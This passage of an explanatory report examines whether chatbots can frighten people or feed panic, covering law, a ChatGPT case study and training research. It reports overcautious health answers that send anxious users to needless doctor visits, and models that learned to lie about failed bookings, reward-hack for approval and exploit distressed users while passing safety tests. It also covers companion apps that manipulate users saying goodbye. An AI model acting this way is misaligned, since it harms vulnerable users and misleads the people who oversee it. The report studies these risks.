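- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Severe, long-lasting panic disorder might count as a disability, but a single past panic attack almost certainly would not.

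None of the four cases above happened in the EU, but they show how the conditions work. The Gemini message would probably not meet them, because it did not lead the student to decide anything. Hourican's case is much stronger. Ani's false claims persuaded him to take a hammer into the street, which he would not otherwise have done, and he could easily have injured someone. The company might argue that role play is not a purposefully manipulative technique, but that defence would be hard to sustain under the Commission's guidelines, which extend the ban to manipulation that a system has learned without anyone intending it.

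Article 5 therefore applies more clearly when a frightening conversation pushes someone into doing something than when it only causes fear. If a chatbot caused a violent panic attack in someone who then went to bed, it would be hard to identify a decision the chatbot had distorted. If the same person drove to hospital in terror, or stayed in the app for another 40 minutes, a regulator would at least have a decision to examine.

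American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

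Neither law forbids a chatbot from frightening an adult. In Mara's invented case, the sleep app could have followed all of these rules and still remarked on her pulse. The rules might not have helped Hourican much either. He knew that Ani was an AI, and the story that drew him in was partly about an AI in danger.

### What a claimant would have to prove about panic

A person who sued over a panic attack would usually have to rely on older, more general law. The details vary by place, but the claim would normally depend on whether the law treats the attack as an injury, whether the company was at fault, and whether the chatbot caused the attack.

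To prove that a panic attack happened, the claimant would need to show a sudden peak and at least four of the thirteen symptoms, which would distinguish it from a fright. A message sent at the time, such as "I can't breathe", would be more convincing than a memory months later. A wristband's record of a racing pulse would help only a little.

The law may not regard a single panic attack as an injury. English courts generally compensate people for psychiatric harm only if they have a recognised illness. Panic disorder qualifies but a single attack does not, so a claimant's case might depend on what happened in the month after the attack. American law varies by state, but many states recognise a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct, severe distress, and either intent or recklessness.

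The meaning of "deliberately" matters in court because a defendant may have been reckless without acting intentionally. A person who directs a chatbot to terrify somebody has acted intentionally. A company that kept a feature after it frightened people in testing might be reckless, and the test results would be the main evidence. A company whose model produced one unforeseeable frightening response would probably have acted neither intentionally nor recklessly, though a claimant could still try to show that it tested the product carelessly or that the product was defective. Generated text describing an intent to frighten the user would add little to any of these arguments.

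Coincidence is less of an obstacle to proving cause here than it is in population statistics. The pooled international surveys give a monthly panic attack rate of 1.6%, and a month contains 4,320 periods of ten minutes. Assuming one attack per person, an ordinary person's chance of an attack in any given ten minutes is about 1 in 270,000, so coincidence is a poor explanation when someone has one within ten minutes of reading that killers are outside. For a patient who has 3.5 attacks a week, like those in the false-heartbeat study, the chance is about 1 in 290, and the company could argue coincidence more plausibly.

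In either case, the company would have a better argument that the user's fear may have been building before the message arrived, since people often turn to a chatbot because they are already anxious. To answer this, the claimant would need to compare people who received a frightening reply with equally anxious people who received a plain one. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the chatbot more probably than not caused the harm. If frightening replies multiply the rate of panic attacks by *r*, the share of attacks after such replies that would not otherwise have happened is (*r* − 1)/*r*. That share is one half when *r* is 2, so the claimant would want evidence that the rate more than doubles. Chatbot companies have conversation logs that could be used to estimate *r*, and a court can order a company to disclose them.

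## Does a chatbot calm a person in panic or keep the fear going?

A chatbot can calm a person in panic and also keep the fear going, sometimes in the same conversation. A frightened person who asks whether they are safe will usually get a calm answer and feel better. But if they need the same answer again ten minutes later, the reassurance may be helping to keep the fear going. A chatbot can cause this kind of harm without making threats or inventing dangers, and each reply may be polite and accurate.

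### The reassurance cycle

Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking to be told that one is safe. It tends to go round in a cycle:

1. A sensation or thought frightens someone. Their heart skips a beat, for example.
2. They check, by taking their pulse, searching online or asking somebody.
3. The answer is good, and the fear drops.
4. Doubt returns. Their pulse may have changed since then, or perhaps they described the symptom badly, so they check again.

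The relief in the third step makes the cycle hard to break because it rewards the checking, and the person never finds out that the fear would have passed without the checking. Pan and colleagues add that repeated checking tends to make people less confident that the danger is over. Much of the research behind this account concerns health anxiety, but Pan and colleagues think the account applies to panic too, because people with panic disorder also check their bodies and ask for reassurance.

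Friends and relatives usually limit the cycle without meaning to, because they sleep, go to work and lose patience. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, and its answers stay patient however many times the person asks.

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examined 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat acts that relieve their distress. In 31 of the posts, people described using AI for such acts, mostly to get reassurance, confess or have decisions made for them. One person, who now asked ChatGPT for reassurance instead of friends, thought the friends took the lack of questions as a sign of recovery. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because it could go into the specifics of any worry.

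The posts are evidence that people use chatbots this way, but they don't indicate how often people do so or whether it makes them worse. Barkhuff sorted the posts alone, and people who are happy with a chatbot's reassurance have less reason to post, though one did write that it always helped. The chatbots were also inconsistent. One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, and another reported that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

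Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer repeated questions or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. A chatbot that declined every repeated question would be dangerous for someone in panic, because a person who asks about chest pain for the fifth time may have a new kind of pain.

### Three years of questions to ChatGPT

In the study by Pan and colleagues, the first author is also the patient. He is in his twenties and had received psychiatric treatment for panic disorder before the study began. In his ChatGPT history from May 2023 to July 2026, he found 87 conversations about panic and related health worries, containing 3,328 messages. He combined them with diaries, clinical records and interviews to reconstruct 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms. He used ChatGPT in 31 of these episodes and is known to have contacted another person in 16. He called the emergency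 services in two episodes and took a benzodiazepine, a fast-acting sedative that his doctor had prescribed, in 25 others.

He then classified 792 of ChatGPT's replies by what they mainly did. Of these, 636 had one clear role:

| Role | What the reply mainly did | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Gave a possible reason for a symptom | 207 |
| Safety checker | Asked about warning signs or advised when to get help | 155 |
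| Reassurance provider | Tried to ease the immediate fear | 114 |
| Interrupter of compulsive self-checking | Pointed out repeated checking and proposed a stopping point | 97 |
| Action guide | Suggested something to do, such as breathing out slowly | 63 |

Of the remaining replies, 71 combined several roles, 59 covered other topics related to panic, and 26 could not be classified, in some cases because ChatGPT had invented context.

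About 15% of the replies with a clear role tried to interrupt his checking, so ChatGPT did not only feed the cycle. But it checked for danger more often than that, and a list of warning signs also gives someone who is afraid of his own body things to look for. In 27 of the 50 cases where ChatGPT moved from safety checking to another role, it moved to reassurance. A doctor would also rule out danger before comforting the patient. The reassurance cycle follows the same order, with relief coming after a check.

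#### Breathing advice he could not follow

During an episode in May 2024, he told ChatGPT that he thought he was going to die and that even slight movement made his heart race. ChatGPT suggested that he sit or half-recline and make each exhale a little longer. He replied that he could not relax his breathing and that his heart rate was still rising.

ChatGPT began discussing whether he was in medical danger instead of offering him an easier step. It said that a heart rate of around 140 can occur in panic but that a chat could not rule out other causes. He reported high blood pressure, then said he felt he would faint if he stood up. ChatGPT told him to call someone and seek emergency care.

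He took his prescribed sedative and did not go to hospital. When he told ChatGPT about the sedative, it listed serious reactions and their warning signs. His panic had begun to ease, but the list made him worry that the medicine would harm him. Schmidt and Telch's list of harmless sensations had a similar effect on their more fearful students.

It is hard to fault ChatGPT for recommending emergency care to someone with a racing heart who was close to fainting. If the conversation harmed him, it was because he had asked for help with his fear and ChatGPT moved his attention from an exercise he could not do to a growing number of signs he had to assess.

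#### More than 30 readings in half an hour

In another episode he felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and was afraid to move in case he died. According to ChatGPT, this reading alone was not an emergency. Its reply also included questions about the dizziness and any warning signs. He measured again, got nearly 160, and asked whether a blood vessel could burst. This time its advice was not to measure again just to see the number fall, unless he had new warning signs.

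Half an hour later he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT pointed to the word "finally", said that he had been waiting for a normal number before letting himself feel safe, and asked him to stop there. He then mentioned for the first time that he had taken more than 30 readings in that half hour. ChatGPT told him to stop measuring, to ask his doctor when and how to do it in future, and to seek urgent care if he had new, persistent or worsening symptoms.

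This was good advice, but nobody knows whether it worked. The normal reading came before the clear request to stop, so that reading may have calmed him. The records show that he recovered without medication, but not whether he put the monitor away.

A conversation from January 2026 suggests how weak such advice can be. ChatGPT told him that he could stop worrying about a new medicine's effect on his blood pressure if his readings stayed within a certain range for the next 48 to 72 hours. He then asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria.

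#### Fit, Closure and Continuity

Pan and colleagues draw three design aims from these episodes. Fit means a person can use the advice in the state they are in. When the breathing exercise failed, a chatbot with better Fit would have offered something simpler or helped him phone somebody. Closure means checking and asking for reassurance come to an end. The researchers advise against routinely ending replies with a request for another symptom or reading, and they want any monitoring plan to come from a clinician. Continuity means useful explanations and human support remain available after the conversation and when symptoms return.

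One explanation did have a lasting benefit. ChatGPT had told him during an earlier attack that rapid breathing can cause numb hands and feet, and he does not remember the numbness troubling him after autumn 2025. But the same conversation included an old breathing remedy that conflicts with current first-aid guidance. It is hard to give a whole conversation a single grade when it can contain both a valuable explanation and unsafe advice.

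Human support is harder to judge. His friends or relatives had sometimes told him to take off his watch, but ChatGPT could not see him looking at it. In later years he called them much less often during attacks, partly to spare them worry. That may have been a sign of recovery, or it may have only looked like one, as with the person on the OCD forum whose friends thought they were better. His counsellor worried that he might withdraw from people if he relied on AI instead of counselling.

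He says his full panic attacks were much less frequent by the end of the three years, but the improvement cannot be attributed to ChatGPT because he also had monthly counselling, medication and a psychiatrist. He is also an unusual patient, with research training and several devices for monitoring his body. He chose, coded and translated the material himself, and his co-authors did not inspect the private archive. Without a medical assessment of each episode, he cannot rule out a physical cause for some of them. The study shows in detail how a chatbot can become part of the reassurance cycle and sometimes challenge it, but it cannot show which is more common among other users. No one has yet tested whether the three aims improve people's health.

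### Can an answer be too cautious?

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI companies have trained some models to be so cautious about health that their answers harm anxious people. When a model mentions a remote danger, recommends watching for symptoms and suggests a doctor "just in case", it protects the company from blame but also gives someone with health anxiety or OCD another thing to check.

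The best evidence on this question comes from research on online searching. Researchers call an escalating spiral of searches and worry "cyberchondria". In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees cited in *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, 38.5% said online health information had made them anxious at some point, and 50.3% said looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. The effect seems to depend on how anxious people already are. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. A review, *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, found a similar pattern across several questionnaire studies.

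Questionnaires cannot establish whether searching worsens anxiety or worsening anxiety leads people to search more. But anxious people are overrepresented among those who search. In another study that Guo and colleagues cite, over half the users of symptom-checker apps scored above the clinical cut-off for health anxiety. So an answer that suits the average person may be wrong for a large share of the people who ask.

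In August 2025, Guo and colleagues asked three chatbots 21 worried questions. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, based the questions on their own past or imagined fears. In one, a dog had passed close by and the person wasn't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini advised them to treat any skin the dog's saliva might have reached and to contact medical authorities right away. ChatGPT and Qwen, a Chinese model, said that the risk of rabies was very low. Gemini recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 of 21 answers, ChatGPT in four and Qwen in none.

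The differences between the models suggest that they don't have to be so cautious. But one of the authors who wrote the questions also judged all the answers. A second person checked only ten, at most one of which contained an unnecessary referral. More importantly, nobody measured whether the answers made anyone more anxious. The evidence that they might comes from the search studies.

#### The cost of missing an emergency

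One objection is that a needless trip to the doctor is only a nuisance compared with a missed heart attack, which can kill. Guo and colleagues reply that this treats anxious people's suffering as acceptable. They also think a good model could avoid both errors, because the wording of a question often reveals anxiety.

Researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool, by comparing 960 of its responses with the judgement of three doctors. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent situations and not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies. Making a model more or less cautious across the board cannot fix both errors, so it needs to get better at distinguishing emergencies from non-urgent cases. Anxious wording is an unreliable clue, because people having heart attacks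 are frightened too.

A calculation with invented figures shows where each side is right. Suppose that missing an emergency is *M* times as bad as raising a needless alarm. Sending someone to hospital is the better choice when the chance of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *M*). If *M* is 1,000, this threshold is about 0.1%, and the chance for a stranger with new chest pain may well be higher. One test question came from someone with chest pain that doctors had already assessed more than 20 times and found harmless. For this person the chance of an emergency is lower, and a needless alarm does more harm because it starts another round of checking. If the alarm is ten times as harmful, *M* falls to 100 and the threshold rises to about 1%. Caution that is right for the stranger can therefore be wrong for this patient.

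### Trials of chatbots as treatment

Only one of the trials discussed here tested a chatbot on panic disorder. In *Efficacy of mobile app-based interactive cognitive behavioral therapy using a chatbot*, Oh, Jang and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 21 patients to a chatbot and 20 to a book about panic disorder. The chatbot chose from prepared replies, so it could not improvise as ChatGPT does. After four weeks, the severity of panic disorder fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the book group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one group can reach statistical significance and the other just miss it even when they differ very little. Compared with the book group, the chatbot group also improved on social phobia but had a higher score for "control helplessness", which appears to be a change for the worse.

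Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, writes its own replies. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry about many things) or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half had access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts only in the first four, while the others stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among Therabot users in all three conditions. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average fall of 31% in their generalised anxiety symptoms, though some of that would probably have happened without treatment.

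The trial did not recruit people for panic disorder, and it compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat. Therabot also had human supervision that an ordinary app lacks. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as participants expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies.

Later results for anxiety are mixed:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials of chatbots that write their own replies. On average these reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations, a small effect that only just reached significance. The effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between clear harm and a very large benefit.
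- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing. Neither chatbot reduced anxiety significantly, and the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.
- A trial described in ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) found lower anxiety after 12 weeks in distressed students who used a chatbot than in those who attended group therapy.
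- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials, most of them of chatbots with prepared replies. Depression improved, but the effect on anxiety was almost exactly zero. Their analysis includes the panic trial, but uses its scores on a general questionnaire about anxiety and depression, so it does not contradict the fall in panic severity.

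There is more evidence on digital treatment for panic disorder in general, including online courses and virtual reality. *Clinician guidance in digital therapeutics for panic disorder*, by Cho, Kim and colleagues, reviewed 40 trials. Programmes guided by a clinician reduced the severity of panic disorder by 0.95 standard deviations more than the comparison treatments did, and programmes that people used alone reduced it by 0.31 more. The summary describes the smaller effect as moderate and concludes that such programmes work, but the results section reports it as a nonsignificant trend. The printed range, 0.05 to 0.68, is not centred on 0.31, so a minus sign is probably missing before the 0.05. The range would then include zero, which would fit the results section.

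People who used a programme alone also showed little change in catastrophic thoughts (0.11, compared with 0.46 for guided programmes). If Clark's model is right, a tool that doesn't change those thoughts, such as a chatbot that only reassures people, may make someone feel better without making the next attack less likely.

These trials followed symptoms over weeks, so they are little help in judging whether a chatbot can calm someone during a panic attack. This is hard to study because attacks peak and fade on their own, and people tend to credit whatever they were doing when the fear faded, including talking to a chatbot.

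### What separates a helpful reply from a harmful one

No trial has compared replies that differ in only one feature, so the following distinctions are inferences from the cases and from what is known about treating panic.

A helpful reply explains something that stays true, such as why fast breathing makes hands tingle, because a judgment about the latest reading stops helping as soon as the person doubts it. Ending a reply with a request for another measurement sends the person back to checking. Warnings are safer if the chatbot names the change that would call for a doctor and doesn't repeat the warning in every message.

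A chatbot's effect also depends on what the person does next. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of a focused CBT training for panic disorder* (Aslam, Jenkin and colleagues, 2025), therapists distinguish safety-seeking behaviours from approach-supporting ones. Roughly, the first are meant to prevent a disaster and the second help someone face what they fear. Talking to a chatbot on the phone while walking round the block could be either, depending on whether the user learns that they can manage the walk or that they need the chatbot.

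A chatbot's reassurance can help the first time but become harmful when repeated. Once a doctor has ruled out other causes, someone who has never had a panic attack before may need to hear that a pounding heart is common in panic. A person who has asked the same question every night for a month probably needs help to stop asking.

Rewarding a system for return visits becomes dangerous here. Suppose the user asks again that night with probability *q* after each answer. The average number of questions is then 1/(1 − *q*), which is 2 if *q* is 0.5 and 10 if *q* is 0.9. A system rewarded for each message would score five times as high with a user whose *q* is 0.9 as with one whose *q* is 0.5. It could raise *q* without frightening anyone, by calling a reading fine for now and offering to look at the next one. The relief would give the user a reason to come back, and the remaining doubt would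 prompt the next question. The next section covers whether training produces such behaviour.

Usage figures alone would not reveal that someone is caught in the reassurance cycle. One of Therabot's developers, quoted by Dartmouth, saw signs of a bond in how often people started conversations themselves and in the rise in use at times such as the middle of the night. Symptoms fell in that trial, which supports his interpretation on average. But people caught in the cycle would show the same pattern of use. The replies they received might all be unalarming, so a filter that looked for threats or frightening claims would let them all through.

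## Would training for engagement or approval teach a system to frighten people?

Training a language model for approval or engagement can teach it to flatter people, lie to them and discourage them from leaving. So far, experiments have not produced a model that learned to frighten people, and rewarding approval mostly seems to make models play danger down. Rewarding time spent or messages sent is more worrying, especially if a model can tell which few users would stay longer when alarmed.

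### How a reward produces behaviour nobody asked for

Companies cannot directly measure whether a conversation helped someone, so they reward something they can count, such as thumbs-up ratings. Reinforcement learning then strengthens any behavior that tends to occur with high ratings, including habits that had nothing to do with why people were pleased.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so they trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with real users, the version with the strongest heart reward earned 28% more hearts than the version without one.

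The chatbot also said goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

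This reward gives little reason to expect frightening behaviour. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, so it did less to keep conversations going. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Alarming messages are usually unwelcome too, so rewarding approval should make them rarer, even when they are true and someone needs to hear them.

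### The thumbs-up experiment

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users approve of harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the rated replies, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

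They used four settings:

- **Therapy:** Users described a harmful temptation, such as drugs or violence, and approved if the model supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip.
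- **Advice:** Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. Background notes portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of the 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did the same when the notes did not call anyone gullible. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward, so the model learned to do it without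 being told to look for vulnerable people.

This result weakens the obvious objection that a model could never learn to frighten people because most of them would hate it. A model may still learn to frighten a minority of users whom it can recognise, even if most users would dislike it.

The model did not learn to frighten anyone, though. It learned to flatter, encourage and lie, and in the therapy and advice settings it learned to withhold warnings about real dangers. It came closest to causing alarm in the booking setting, where it sometimes raised doubts about a trip, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. That might worry a traveller slightly, but it helped the model avoid a bad rating.

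The experiment's design largely explains why the model did not frighten users. The simulated users rewarded agreement and good news, and none of them gave higher ratings because they were afraid. The training method could also strengthen only replies that the model produced, and a model with safety training would seldom threaten people by chance. The experiment therefore did not test what would happen if some users rewarded fear.

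#### Why the fixes and tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up as much as 75% of it, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely declined. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Similarly, a companion might still learn subtler ways of causing worry if a filter removed threats from its training data.

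Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. On two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, there was no difference. This is unsurprising, since the model misbehaved only with a particular kind of user, and the tests included no such users. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the model much safer.

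The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so an investigator who searched it for intent to harm might find only good intentions. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues think that at least a small minority of people plausibly give ratings like these, but they did not measure how many. The Llama model was also small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the researchers found similar effects in another family of models with up to 27 billion.

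### What later experiments add

A later study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), also trained a small model on feedback from biased users. When biased users made up nearly 40% of all users, the model became markedly less honest on a general test of deception. That share is much larger than the 2% in the earlier study, but the results are compatible. A few exploitable users may be enough to teach a model to mistreat people like them, but changing how it treats everyone may take many more.

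El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. In a social media setting, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. Such a large percentage increase can start from a very low level, and disinformation need not be frightening. But the result suggests that telling a model not to do something may not be enough to counteract a reward for doing it.

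#### Engagement training on real users

Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

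The model's tone became more pleasant over these 15 versions: the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and fewer replies sounded preachy. This is the best evidence that engagement training does not inevitably lead a model to frighten users, because it comes from a real product. However, it is evidence about average replies. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list cover things like emojis, lists and needless refusals, but not fear or distress, so the measures could have missed a change that affected only a few anxious people.

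One of Meta's signals could reward alarm directly. It predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which Nie and colleagues treat as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. Someone who has just read something worrying about their health is also likely to reply that quickly. The researchers used this signal to help choose training examples but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because they found user signals too easy for a model to exploit.

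Meta had already seen training push too hard on an imperfect reward. For the twelfth version, the model that predicted users' preferences scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons, but people used the characters 2.9% less in the live test. Meta now aims to keep the new replies' win rate in such comparisons below 65%. It adopted this precaution to protect engagement, but the precaution also limits how far training can reinforce any odd behaviour, including alarming behaviour.

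#### Using a customer's distress

A model may not need special training to take advantage of anxious people. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden business goal through their instructions. In each scenario, they found out which of two options the model would normally recommend, then told it to promote the other. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as feeling very anxious and being unable to think straight, while matched customers said the opposite.

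Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money troubles to do so. This included using the customer's situation as a reason to decide immediately or to stop asking other people. In the nine open models, which anyone can download, distress raised the rate of such exploitation by 6.7 percentage points compared with calm customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so the behaviour is avoidable.

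This experiment tested obedience to an instruction, so it does not show what models would learn from a reward. The models also used existing anxiety rather than creating it. But the experiment shows that many models can identify an anxious person from one sentence and treat them differently, and a model would need that ability to aim fear at the people most likely to respond to it.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

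A companion app has the most to gain from keeping users when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users explicitly said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chat datasets, and more often in long conversations. They then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list.

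Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that design matters. That is plausible, but it rests on a single app.

The audit cannot show that training for engagement caused the behaviour. The researchers say it could have come from training or from developers' instructions. On some of the apps, users had created the companion characters, and a possessive character may have been following its description.

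To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange like this and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

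| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed afterwards | Pushed back, among those who wrote again | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | – | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |
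| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| Hints at something it has yet to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| Describes physically stopping the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |

The apps also ignored the goodbye in 3% of manipulative replies, but the experiments did not test this tactic. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral farewell did. Curiosity explained why the hint worked. Anger led people to write more messages and words, often to object, but did not explain how long they stayed. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of these effects. The researchers did not ask about fear, so they could not tell whether it kept anyone in the chat. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

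None of these tactics warns the user of danger. The hint appeals to "fear of missing out", which is closer to curiosity than to the fear in a panic attack. Pretending to physically restrain the user was the most threatening tactic. It kept people about 47 seconds longer than the neutral farewell did, but it also produced the strongest intention to quit.

A companion's reaction to a break-up can be much more frightening. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion told her that it would kill itself if she left. She did not go back to it, and said that the threat had scared her a lot and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the companion and based it on a book character with a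 mental illness, so the threat may have been role play.

More commonly, the companions in that study kept people talking with constant follow-up questions and expressions of affection. Similarly, in the chat logs described earlier from people harmed by chatbots, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue for longer after romantic messages and after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient or ascribed grand significance to the user. If a reward for engagement reinforces behavior that already accompanies long conversations, it would probably reinforce romance and flattery before it reinforced frightening people.

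### A sum with invented numbers

Whether fear pays depends on who receives it. Suppose that 2% of users stay 30 minutes longer when a chatbot alarms them, and that the other 98% leave 10 minutes sooner. If it alarms everyone, the average session changes by:

0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.2 minutes

A reward for session length would soon eliminate this behaviour. But suppose the model can guess from people's messages who is susceptible. It correctly flags 80% of them, and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. If it alarms only the people it has flagged, the change is:

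0.80 × 0.02 × 30 − 0.02 × 0.98 × 10 ≈ +0.28 minutes

The behaviour now earns a small reward. Out of a million users, the model would alarm 16,000 who are susceptible and 19,600 who are not. More than half of the people it alarmed would therefore leave sooner, but average session length would still rise.

The gain is only about 17 seconds per user. It disappears if the model wrongly flags more than about 4.9% of the people who are not susceptible, or if each false alarm reduces use by more than about 24.5 minutes, perhaps because some people never return. A company that measures only the following week, as Meta did in its tests, would miss part of that reduction.

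There are also easier ways to prolong a session than frightening people. In the farewell experiment, the hint kept people 82 seconds longer on average than the neutral reply, without requiring a guess about who was susceptible. Training for session length would probably produce that tactic first. But a model can learn to treat users differently, so it could still learn to alarm the few on whom alarm works better.

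Measures of average tone would hardly reveal it. The model in the example alarms 3.6% of users. Suppose that 60% of all replies are positive, as in Meta's latest versions, and that every user is equally active. Even if the alarmed users never received another positive reply, the share of positive replies would fall by only about two points.

### Why fear might not pay

The sum assumes that some people stay longer when alarmed, but nobody has measured how many do. Panic may instead drive people away. Someone having a panic attack may put down the phone or call an ambulance, and later avoid the app, as people with panic disorder avoid places where they have panicked. The ratings for the most coercive farewells also suggest that people may leave, although they record what people said they would do rather than what they did.

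Frightening messages should also earn bad ratings. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be active in the second week, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid whatever provokes those ratings. Frightening messages are also easy to notice and share. The Gemini reply to the Michigan student became national news through a screenshot, and a participant in the farewell experiment posted the companion's reply on Reddit, where others called it clingy and possessive. Fear may not be persuasive either, since an experiment covered in a later section found that fear appeals were associated with less persuasion.

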